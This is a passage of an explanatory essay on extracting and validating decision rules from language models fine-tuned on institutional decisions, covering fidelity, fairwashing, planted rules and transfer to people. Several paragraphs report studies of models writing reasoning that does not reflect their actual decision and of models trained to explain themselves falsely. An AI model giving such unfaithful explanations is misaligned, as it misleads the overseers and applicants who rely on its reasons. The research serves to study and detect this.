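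The evaluation measured how often the model's decisions matched the lenders', how readable and polite its explanations were, and what readers thought of them. With the loan officers' prompt, accuracy rose from 62.7% before training to 84.5% after. Approving every applicant would score about 75%, and the best conventional program scored 88.1%. Three loan professionals each compared ten pairs of explanations, and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's in 24 of the 30 comparisons. Members of the public preferred the trained model's letters in 418 of 536 comparisons. The untrained model was wrong much more often, so some of these preferences may reflect better decisions rather than better explanations.

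None of this measures faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues argue that the explanation is tied to the decision because the model writes it first and the reward for a correct decision also reinforces the words that led to it. But an explanation written first may not determine the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that could read a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the model often changed its answer and wrote reasoning to match, with false premises, conclusions that didn't follow, or both.

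LEXMA would be easy to test directly. The researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the applications, but an example in the paper still includes the percentage of minority residents in the applicant's neighbourhood. They could change that percentage and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions it.

The published figures also cast doubt on LEXMA's claim that the tone adapter does not change the decision rule. The precision and recall with the applicants' prompt imply that the share of applications the model approved rose from about 75% to 88% after the tone training, although accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.5% and F1 stayed at 0.893. Of the applications that lenders had denied, the model approved about 31% before the tone training and 61% afterwards. A loan officer and an applicant could therefore receive explanations of opposite decisions on the same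 application.

### Why sound reasons don't add up to a rule

Suppose that an insurer solves all these problems, and every reason its model gives is true. Its analyst might hope to collect the reasons and read the rule off them. These three invented claims show why that can fail:

| Filed on | Garage's report | Amount | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12 | yes | £900 | pay | The claim was in time and included a report. |
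| Day 20 | no | £1,500 | refuse | There was no report. |
| Day 60 | yes | £700 | refuse | The claim was too late. |

One rule that fits is to pay claims filed within 30 days that include a garage's report. Another is to pay claims filed within 45 days that either include a report or are for less than £500. Both rules produce all three decisions, and the reasons are sound under both. Adding a report to the second claim would get it paid under either rule, and so would filing the third claim on day 10. But a £300 claim filed on day 38 without a report would be refused under the first rule and paid under the second.

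The reasons don't distinguish between the two rules because each one mentions only what mattered in its own case. "Too late" fully answers a customer who filed on day 60, but it doesn't show whether the deadline was day 30 or day 45. Similarly, the letter about the £1,500 claim need not mention an exemption for small claims. A thousand more letters about similar claims wouldn't distinguish between the rules either, even if every letter gave the true reason.

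*Recon* illustrates a related difficulty with the example of a customer who orders orange juice. "I was thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both explain the order, but only the second helps to predict the customer's next order. Refusal letters tend to give the first kind of reason, since they only have to justify one decision.

The model's letters cite deadlines, reports and amounts, so they are still a good source of features for a tree fitted to all the decisions. To find the deadline itself, the analyst needs the model's decisions on claims, real or invented, filed between day 31 and day 45.

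## Testing an extracted rule

The same checks apply to any extracted rule, whether it came from a decision tree, a list of principles or the model's own letters. They need only the rule, the fine-tuned model and some cases. Most of the evidence on their results comes from public benchmarks and planted rules, and hardly any from casework.

### Fidelity and the commonest answer

If a model approves 95% of applications, the rule "approve everything" has a fidelity of 95%. An adjusted score measures how much of the remaining gap a rule closes:

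adjusted fidelity = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F is the rule's fidelity, and F₀ is the fidelity of always giving the most common answer. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule that does no better than F₀ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. J-Miner's scorecard for spam had a fidelity of 98.3%, and F₀ was 50.0%, so its adjusted fidelity is 0.483/0.5, or about 0.97. For sarcastic headlines, the figures were 75.0% and 54.8%, for an adjusted fidelity of about 0.45.

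The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Gao and colleagues also tested J-Miner on a task with seven possible answers, where its fidelity was 86.3%, compared with 90.5% for toxic comments. Always giving the most common answer scored 14.0% on the seven-answer task and 57.2% on toxic comments, so the adjusted scores are 0.84 and 0.78.

At the invented insurer, the model paid 71 of the 100 test claims, so "always pay" agrees with it on 71. The extracted rule agrees on 95, an improvement of 24 out of a possible 29, and scores 0.83. The manual agrees on only 65 and scores −0.21.

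When a model gives the same answer in most cases, the adjusted score depends on very few of them. If a model approves 95% of applications, a sample of 100 contains about five refusals, and a single mismatch changes the adjusted score by 0.2. It helps to collect several hundred refusals and report fidelity separately for approvals and refusals. A rule that matches 99% of approvals but only 40% of refusals still has 96% fidelity overall.

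### Where the model and the record disagree

A rule can also score well by predicting the recorded decision instead of the model's, so the cases where the model departs from the record should be scored separately, as in the J-Miner experiments. If the model agrees with the record on 92% of cases, a rule that always gives the recorded decision has 92% fidelity overall but zero on the remaining 8%.

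J-Miner's scorecards matched the models on about two-thirds of the cases where the models disagreed with the labels, ranging from 77% for formality to 50% for spam. A high overall score can reveal little when such disagreements are rare. The spam model disagreed with the labels on only six of 300 messages, and the scorecard matched it on three of them. Six cases are too few to judge a rule by, and the more accurate the model is, the more test cases an institution needs to find enough disagreements.

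In real records, when the model and the clerk disagree, the model may be right and the clerk wrong. A rule that merely predicts the sensible decision would match the model on those claims too. The insurer could ask experienced staff to decide the disputed claims again without seeing either decision, then score the rule only on the claims where the staff agree with the clerk.

People also make the opposite mistake and treat fidelity as evidence of accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs in a public dataset, then fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula had an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. The size of the gap between the first formula's two scores is doubtful,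 because if all the figures came from the same cases, a simple linear correction would raise the network's own score against the costs from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe. Even so, a rule's agreement with the network is clearly a different measure from its agreement with the actual costs.

Even perfect scores on both would not show that the model decides the way the staff do. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that predict a phenomenon perfectly, only one of which works the way the phenomenon does. A correct explanation of either model would pass the same tests, so passing them can't justify a belief about the phenomenon.

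### Unusual cases and changed conditions

A rule's fidelity on ordinary cases may not carry over to unusual ones. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, and again fitted a linear formula to it. The formula's fidelity was about 0.65 within that range but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. Part of this drop may come from the measure, since R² tends to be lower when a group's predictions vary less. Steady fidelity also doesn't show that the model still works. For the highest-income tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network was so inaccurate that the formula predicted real prices better than the network did.

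*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared models with simplified versions, including on programming languages absent from the training data. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but matched them less closely on new kinds of data, where they often performed worse. So an extracted rule may fail on a new type of claim that the model handles well.

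An analyst can prepare for this by extracting the rule from older claims and testing it on the most recent months, scoring each office and type of claim separately. She should add cases that each isolate a single condition, like those in the welfare-benefit experiments. If the insurer extends its deadline and retrains the model, she has to extract a new rule, because the old one describes a model no longer in use.

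A change in the caseload can make a rule inaccurate even if the model stays the same. If customers start sending photographs through an app instead of reports from garages, a rule that requires a report will refuse most new claims, even if the model would approve them. Comparing the rule with the model on a few hundred new claims each month would reveal this quickly.

### Changing the factor the rule names

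An analyst can test a whole rule much as the previous section tested a single reason, by changing the fact that the reason cites. She alters the factor named in the rule across many files and counts how often the model's decision changes as the rule predicts. Her choice of alterations matters because a model may respond to either of two facts that usually occur together.

Suppose that every file with a garage's report also contains the garage's invoice, and that the model pays if it finds either one. On past claims, "pay if there is a report" and "pay if there is an invoice" both have a fidelity of 100%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the equivalent problem inside a small network, where either of two parts is enough to produce the output. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the two candidates are equally simple. Setting one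 part at a time does settle it, and the insurer can do the same with documents:

| Documents in the file | Model | "Pay if report" | "Pay if invoice" | "Pay if either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | pay | pay | pay | pay |
| Report only | pay | pay | refuse | pay |
| Invoice only | pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| Neither | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Only the last rule matches the model in every row. An analyst who only removed reports from complete files would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores reports.

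She also needs comparison edits, like the random deletions in the J-Miner experiments, because any change to a file may affect the model's decision. Editing a fact that the rule leaves out is useful too, because the decision should then stay the same.

A check on an extracted rule is useful only if the rule can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point and cites a 2018 experiment in which some explanation methods gave the same output even after researchers randomised the model's weights. Such an explanation can't be about what the model learned. The insurer could run its whole extraction procedure on the base model, or on a model trained on the same files with the decisions shuffled. If the procedure produces the same rule, the rule probably reflects general knowledge about insurance.

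Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a tiny network to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is yes. They found many incompatible accounts of its internal workings that passed strict causal tests. This matters less to an insurer than to someone studying networks, because all these accounts predict the same decisions.

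### Several rules with the same fidelity

Two rules that each match the model on 95% of cases can disagree with each other on as many as 10%. An analyst who stops at the first good rule won't know how other good rules differ from it.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how much the structure of an extracted decision tree varies between runs. They fitted a tree to the same fixed model 100 times, each time with freshly generated cases. The trees had many different structures when the method used up to 10,000 cases for each question in the tree, but all 100 had the same structure when it used up to a million. Agreement with the model was about 95% at either size, so measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed the instability.

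The instability arises when two candidate questions are almost equally good, so that chance decides between them. Zhou and colleagues estimate the probability p that a new sample would favour the other question. If p exceeds an acceptable level α, they increase the number of cases from n to

n′ = n·(z_α / z_p)²

where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With 1,000 cases and p = 30%, reducing the risk to 10% takes about 6,000 cases. With p = 45%, it takes about 104,000.

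On data from an 88-item depression questionnaire, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure when the researchers allowed up to 500,000 cases for each question in a tree. A later comparison in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) found no stable structure on breast cancer data. Generating 500,000 table rows is easy, but an insurer could hardly write that many realistic letters to settle one question.

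Methods that examine the model's internals can also be unstable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied circuit discovery, which looks for the connections in a network that produce a given behaviour. In the study, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst must make, with all settings taken from published work, and used a program to turn each circuit into the kind of statement the EU's AI Act requires in technical documentation. Pairs of setting combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

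Much of this disagreement concerned the size of the circuits. It fell to 27% when Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. The study covers one small model and one task, but its measure would work for any extracted rule. If N runs of a procedure produce several different rules, and rule c appears n_c times, the chance that two runs disagree is

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

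Suppose that 20 runs produce one rule 12 times, a second 5 times and a third 3 times. Two runs picked at random from the 20 then disagree 58% of the time, so the analyst should be reluctant to treat the first rule as the definitive one.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real-world datasets and eight models. It found that the methods often conflicted and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. When explanations predict the same observations, more cases of the usual kind can't distinguish between them, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains.

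To choose between two extracted rules, the analyst needs a file on which they give different decisions, as she does with rival rules that fit the same record. Here, though, she can run the model on the file instead of asking the staff. If no such file is possible, she can keep whichever rule is easier to read.

### Fairwashing

Someone choosing among rules of similar fidelity can also pick one that makes a biased model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a rule list can match a biased model closely and still look much fairer. The paper measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. On public income data, the gap was 13 percentage points for the model and about 6 for a rule list with 90.8% fidelity. On reoffending data, it was 17 points for the model and 8 for a rule list with 74.8% fidelity.

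The second rule list describes the model poorly, since it fails to reproduce a quarter of the model's decisions. The first looks better, but about three-quarters of the people in the income data earn less than the threshold, so its adjusted fidelity would be well below 90.8%. A reader who saw only the first list and its 90.8% fidelity would still probably accept it.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because a manager choosing among several rules with similar scores may sincerely prefer the one that doesn't mention surnames. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the related question of whether researchers who find no sign of deception in a simplified stand-in for a model's internals can conclude that the model itself is safe. Similarly, a rule that doesn't mention surnames doesn't show that the model ignores them. The insurer has to test the model itself, by comparing its decisions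 across groups and by changing the names in otherwise identical files. It should also decide how to choose a rule before it sees the candidates, and keep the ones it rejects.

### What planted rules can show

Planted-rule experiments provide a known correct answer, which all these checks lack. The one closest to casework is *Pando*, a set of 720 small models that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model learned a random decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A language model was then given ten of the trained model's decisions and wrote a rule, which a second language model applied to new cases.

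The table shows results for models trained only on decisions, with and without relevance patching. This tool traces an answer back to the facts that contributed to it. The last two columns give F1 scores for naming the right facts.

| Facts in the planted rule | Fidelity, no tool | Fidelity, with tool | Right facts, no tool | Right facts, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
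| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

The planted trees produced a yes between 40% and 60% of the time, so always giving the most common answer would score between 50% and 60%. With four facts, the recovered rules scored barely higher. However, ten decisions are very few for a tree with 15 questions, and an insurer could collect thousands.

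The main advantage of planting a rule is that it lets researchers separate errors in the choice of facts from errors in the thresholds, which they could not do with real casework. The last two columns show that, with four facts, the tool improved the choice of facts by 23 points but fidelity by less than 4 points. This suggests that the recovered rules often used the right facts with the wrong thresholds.

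Zhong and colleagues could also train a model to explain itself truthfully or falsely. Asking for its reasons raised fidelity from 73.0% to 81.8% after they trained it to give true ones, and lowered fidelity from 75.0% to 73.1% after they trained it to give false ones.

Planted rules are much cleaner than casework. In Pando, every relevant fact has a name and appears in the input, no rule depends on more than four facts, and the training decisions contain no mistakes. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are informative because a tool that fails under these easy conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. Most of the tools that read the models' internals failed, adding almost nothing to what could be learned from the ten decisions alone.

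Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a rule can damage a model, whereas the argument above assumes that it only makes the model easier to read. They retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules with a gentler method, because the originals had become worse at conversation and wrote unnatural reasoning. The logit lens, the simpler of the two lenses in the J-Miner experiments, tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models that regained the most general ability. Some of the failures in Pando may therefore come from damaged models rather than weak tools.

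Other models with planted habits may be too easy a test. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They matched the models for how often the habit appeared, yet the success of tools that read the models' internals still varied widely. It was often lower when the researchers mixed the habit into the model's original training, and generally far lower when the model had learned the habit from another model's answers. An institution's model is loosely similar to this last kind, since it learns from its staff's answers.

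Planted rules can also be more realistic. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer medical exam questions with one of three biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. An insurer could go further by planting a rule in its own files. It would choose a harmless detail, reverse the recorded decisions on claims that contain it, train a copy of the model on the altered record, and run its usual extraction procedure. By varying how many claims contain the detail, it could learn how rare a condition has to be before the procedure misses it. The files would be as untidy as real ones, but the planted rule would still be simpler than most of the rules the staff apply.

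### Review by the institution's staff

The natural final test is to show the rule to the people whose decisions the model learned from. A limited search of preprints found no study that extracted rules from a model trained on an institution's real decisions and had that institution's staff judge the rules. One may exist, especially in law or medicine.

The closest examples are each incomplete. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the 90 paragraphs of a lender's written policy. Across five runs it found 37 different rules, 33 of them in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This is good evidence that the extraction is repeatable, but the rules came from the written policy, so they don't show how the lender actually decides. *VisRuler* (2021) describes almost exactly the study that is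 missing, in which a bank manager reviews rules from models trained on 1,000 past loan decisions, but the manager and his review are hypothetical.

A rule can sound right to staff without being true of the model. Claims handlers reviewing the rules may approve one because it resembles the manual, or reject an accurate one because it embarrasses them. The insurer could mix the extracted rules with invented ones and rules from the base model, then ask the handlers which describe how the office decides. If they can't tell the extracted rules from the others, their approval is little evidence that a rule is accurate. The insurer would ask separately which rules the office ought to follow, since a handler may recognise a habit and still think it wrong.

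The handlers should also decide some test claims before they see any rule, including claims on which the candidate rules disagree. Comparing a rule with these decisions can show whether it matches the office's practice, even if the handlers' opinions of the rule don't show this.

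## Whether people and other systems can use what was extracted

A rule can pass every check in the previous section and still be too vague or too long for people to apply. Extraction has transferred knowledge only if someone who lacked that knowledge makes better decisions with it. The evidence comes from maths tutoring, judges' real decisions, chess and a public set of medical cases. None of the studies starts from a language model fine-tuned on an institution's decisions, so each covers only part of the process of extracting knowledge from such a model and using it to improve a clerk's decisions.

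### Novice tutors

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tests most directly whether people can use what was extracted. It uses excerpts from real tutoring sessions, each ending with a young pupil's mistake. A novice tutor had replied to each mistake, and an expert teacher later wrote a better reply. In one excerpt, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

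The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. It produced eight: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and finish with encouragement. GPT-4o read the examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, so the study shows whether people can use such steps, not whether anyone can recover them from a model's weights.

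The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored maths. All of them saw the same three examples of expert replies, and four of the five groups also received a set of steps. Each person replied to five new mistakes, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored, averaged over the two ratings.

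| Guidance | Novices | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with expert tutors | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The last group did significantly better than every other group and beat the group with the experts' own steps by 0.52 points. Its average was close to the experts', but the 95% interval for the difference is wide, running from an expert lead of 0.61 to a novice lead of 0.78.

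Most of the advantage over the experts' own steps was in tone. The last group scored 0.82 points higher for caring, while the difference in usefulness could have been due to chance. About 60% of its replies opened with a phrase like "Great job", compared with about 40% in the group whose steps GPT-4o had written without seeing conversations. Under the eight steps, a tutor begins by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anyone can do at once. The experts' version lists encouragement as one of about ten strategies to choose from.

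The experts may therefore have known what to do but described it in a form that was hard to use. Their three steps are to classify the error, the strategy and the intention behind the strategy, which doesn't tell the tutor what to write. GPT-4o's steps also lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to three, although they came from the same conversations. The test of whether experts can explain themselves would be fairer if someone first rewrote the interview results as plain instructions.

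The researchers also had GPT-4o write replies itself with different kinds of guidance. Replies based on general tips for correcting students, from a college's training page, were about as good overall as those based on the eight steps. They scored 0.31 points higher on caring and 0.40 lower on usefulness. The conversations therefore mainly added guidance on teaching maths to ordinary good advice. The benefit also depended on the model, since steps that the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku extracted didn't improve its replies.

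GPT-4o both wrote the steps and graded the results, so the researchers asked eight people with maths tutoring experience to rate 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o's grading is therefore least reliable for usefulness, which probably matters most to pupils. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more.

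The comparison with the unguided group is also slightly unfair. The researchers removed people who couldn't tell which steps they had been given, and people who had been given none could hardly fail that check. The removals have little effect on the comparison between the eight steps and the experts' three, because those groups kept similar numbers of people.

An insurer could run the same experiment on new clerks and count how often they reach the decision that experienced staff agree on. That would be a better measure of success than having a model rate their work.

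### Judges and mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used records of judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, about which defendants wait for trial in jail. The law tells judges to base these decisions on the risk that the defendant poses. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

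Something in the faces was evidently related to the decisions, but the network could not name it. Heat maps of the most influential pixels didn't help. When the researchers tried one on a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face, and a heat map doesn't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction. They developed this procedure instead:

1. **Build a face generator.** They trained a second network on the mug shots until it could produce realistic new ones.
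2. **Alter a face.** Starting from a generated face, they changed it in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention, while keeping it realistic. In one pair, the prediction was 13% for one face and 41% for the other.
3. **Train people on the pairs.** They asked 54 people which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and told them the answer each time. Accuracy began near 50% and reached 67% after 30 pairs.
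4. **Ask what differs.** Nearly 40% of these people mentioned how well-groomed the person was.
5. **Check the name.** Other people rated real mug shots for grooming, and the researchers tested whether the ratings predicted the network's output. They did.
6. **Repeat without the first feature.** The researchers trained a new network on detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and generated new pairs. About 22% of comments on these described a fuller or heavier face.

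The network's predictions were lower for defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced, and judges detained them less often. Step 5 is essential because people asked to find a difference between two pictures will usually find one, and even a description that many people agree on could be unrelated to the network's predictions.

The next table shows how much of the variation in the network's predictions and in the judges' decisions each set of features accounts for. The known features include age, sex, race, skin tone, ratings of qualities such as attractiveness, and people's guesses about whom the judge would detain.

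| Features | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Both, plus all known features | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| The network's prediction itself | – | 3.3% |

The two named features account for 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. The known features alone account for 22.3%, and adding the two named ones raises the total by five points, leaving nearly three-quarters unexplained. Some of the remainder may be error in the network that is unrelated to the judges. But the two features also carry less than a fifth of the information about judges' decisions that the network's prediction does (0.6 out of 3.3, in the last column). Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two rounds because they wanted to show that the procedure works, and further rounds might yield more features.

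Small percentages like these can still matter to the people affected. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced.

The researchers also consulted 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, the staff talked about criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, and the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Yet their guesses about who had been detained were about as good as the network's. The staff's guesses and the network's predictions each accounted for roughly 1.7% of the variation in a sample of 360 forecasts, and together they accounted for 3.4%. Combining them would have added little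 if both relied on the same cues, so people who know a decision-maker well can still lack most of what a model has learned about the same decisions.

This is closer to a staff review of an extracted rule than the examples in the previous section are. But the staff were not judges, and the researchers asked them what they had noticed rather than whether the two features seemed right.

It is less clear that anyone became better at predicting judges' decisions. The 67% accuracy in step 3 was for artificial pairs, which differ mainly in whatever the network responds to. On pairs of real mug shots, ordinary people picked the detained defendant 51.4% of the time. Researchers could test transfer directly by telling a new group about grooming and heavy faces and seeing whether that figure rises.

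Judges should not adopt this rule, however well it transfers, but new judges could learn from it what to disregard. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges' response to faces is a mistake. Among released defendants, rearrests rose with the network's prediction, but only about half as steeply as they would if judges were using the face purely as a sign of risk.

The procedure could be adapted to letters and emails. A language model would rewrite a claim in small steps to make the fine-tuned model more likely to refuse it, and clerks would describe what had changed. They might name a side effect of the rewriting, such as a change of tone. Rating real files for each named feature, as in step 5, would show whether that feature predicts the model's decisions on unaltered claims.

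### Chess concepts without names

People can also learn from a model without putting the lesson into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found ideas in the activations of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to chess grandmasters. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so there was no decision record to recover. The researchers were looking for ideas that people did not already have.

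They represented each concept as a direction v in the activations, as TCAV does, but had no labelled examples to start from. Instead, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse sequences that it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after the same number of moves in a chosen and a rejected sequence, they looked for a v with

v·z⁺ > v·z⁻

at every move, and with as few non-zero entries as possible. Such a direction represents something that is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. The method also allows the reverse, for plans that avoid something.

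This gave too many candidates, so the researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another program. For each candidate, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest, which weren't clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

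An insurer could use the first filter before asking busy staff to study a possible criterion. It could train the base model on a few dozen claims that illustrate the criterion, then check whether the model does better on other claims of the same kind.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

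| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, partly because there were only four players. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned the more general lesson of looking for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have shown how much that lesson helps. The researchers made this comparison with the earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random ones.

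The grandmasters never received a name or description of any concept, and the researchers also found the concepts hard to describe. One involves provoking a small weakness near the opponent's king so that the player can give up the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

If an insurer's analyst finds a criterion that nobody can put into words, she could try teaching it to clerks with well-chosen claims. The clerks might learn to apply it, but it would lack the main benefits of a readable rule, which are that a manager can check it and a customer can dispute it. Clerks would also copy any bad decisions among the examples, whereas chess players can test AlphaZero's plans by playing them.

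### Machines that apply written rules

Many institutions will give an extracted rule to another language model, which may misapply it even when the rule is complete and correct. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with lung cancer treatment guidelines and 1,000 cases from a public benchmark. Before recommending a treatment, a system has to decide which of nine scenarios a patient belongs to. The study compared a language model with an ordinary program that executes the guidelines' rules, and gave both the same facts about each patient, including the correct stage of the disease.

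| How the scenario was chosen | All cases | Cancer had not spread | Cancer had spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model with the written entry rules too | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Program | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

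The written rules raised the model's score by 21 points, but the program still scored 20 points higher. Almost all of that gap came from patients whose cancer had spread. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help overall, and worked examples made results worse. With the examples, the model still found the right broad group of scenarios in 93.3% of cases, but often chose the wrong scenario within it.

The program's 79.9% was scored against reference answers that came from a keyword search of the clinicians' treatment plans. Where the program's answer differs, the clinicians may have departed from the guideline, the search may have misclassified a plan, or the code may not express the guideline correctly. The score therefore does not show that the program misapplied the rules in a fifth of cases. An insurer that ran its manual as a program and compared the results with its staff's decisions would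 face the same uncertainty.

A program also depends on the facts it receives. The program chose the right scenario 67.0% of the time when a language model had to work out the facts from the patient's record, but only 24.7% of the time when it received just a loose description of the patient and the model's own guess at the stage. Lu and colleagues therefore use the language model to fill in a fixed set of facts and leave the decision to the program. For an insurer, the model would record the filing date and whether an agent had promised cover in writing, and a few lines of code would apply the deadline and its exception. This works only for criteria that someone can break down into definite facts, which excludes "adequate documentation".

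The models in the study had only seven or eight billion weights. Larger ones probably follow written rules better, and the researchers used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help turn the guidelines into code. The gap also depends on the task. On a set of multiple-choice questions about other guidelines, the program beat the best method that used only a language model by less than half a point. Since different executors can reach different decisions from the same list of principles, an institution should test its rule with the executor it intends to use.

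### The share of the gain that a rule recovers

The most direct test of an extracted rule is to give it to the base model as a prompt. If the rule contains what fine-tuning added, the base model should now decide about as well as the fine-tuned one. The result can be expressed as a share of the gain from fine-tuning:

share = (R − P) / (T − P)

P is the base model's accuracy with the best prompt the experts could write, R is its accuracy with the extracted rule, and T is the fine-tuned model's accuracy. All three need to be measured on the same new cases. A share of 0 means the rule gives the same accuracy as the experts' prompt, and a share of 1 means it gives the same accuracy as fine-tuning. The share is negative if the rule gives lower accuracy than the prompt.

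Bridgewater's figures illustrate the calculation. The best prompted model reached 78.2% and the fine-tuned one 84.7%. If a model prompted with a rule extracted from the fine-tuned model reached 81.0%, an invented figure, the share of the fine-tuning gain recovered would be 2.8/6.5, or about 43%. The other 57% would be knowledge that the rule did not capture or that the prompted model did not apply.

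However, the two real figures come from different models. The best of the general models scored 78.2%, while Qwen3-235B scored 44.8% before training and 84.7% after. If Qwen had produced the invented 81.0%, and P were its own 44.8%, the share would be 36.2/39.9, or about 91%. The same rule could therefore appear to recover less than half of the gain or nearly all of it, depending on which score is used as P.

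Neither figure would isolate the effect of the extracted rule. The first compares models with different abilities, so changing the model could raise or lower the score even if the rule stayed the same. The second includes any improvement that Bridgewater's experts might have been able to produce by instructing Qwen themselves. A clean test would use Qwen throughout, first with the experts' full instructions, then with the extracted rule, and finally after fine-tuning.

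The test also needs many cases, because its result is one small difference divided by another. Suppose that in 1,000 test cases, replacing the experts' prompt with the rule corrects 64 decisions and spoils 36. The net gain is 28 decisions, or 2.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Even if the 6.5-point gain from fine-tuning were known exactly, the rule's share of that gain could be anything from about 13% to 73%. With 10,000 cases and the same proportions, the range would be about 34% to 53%.

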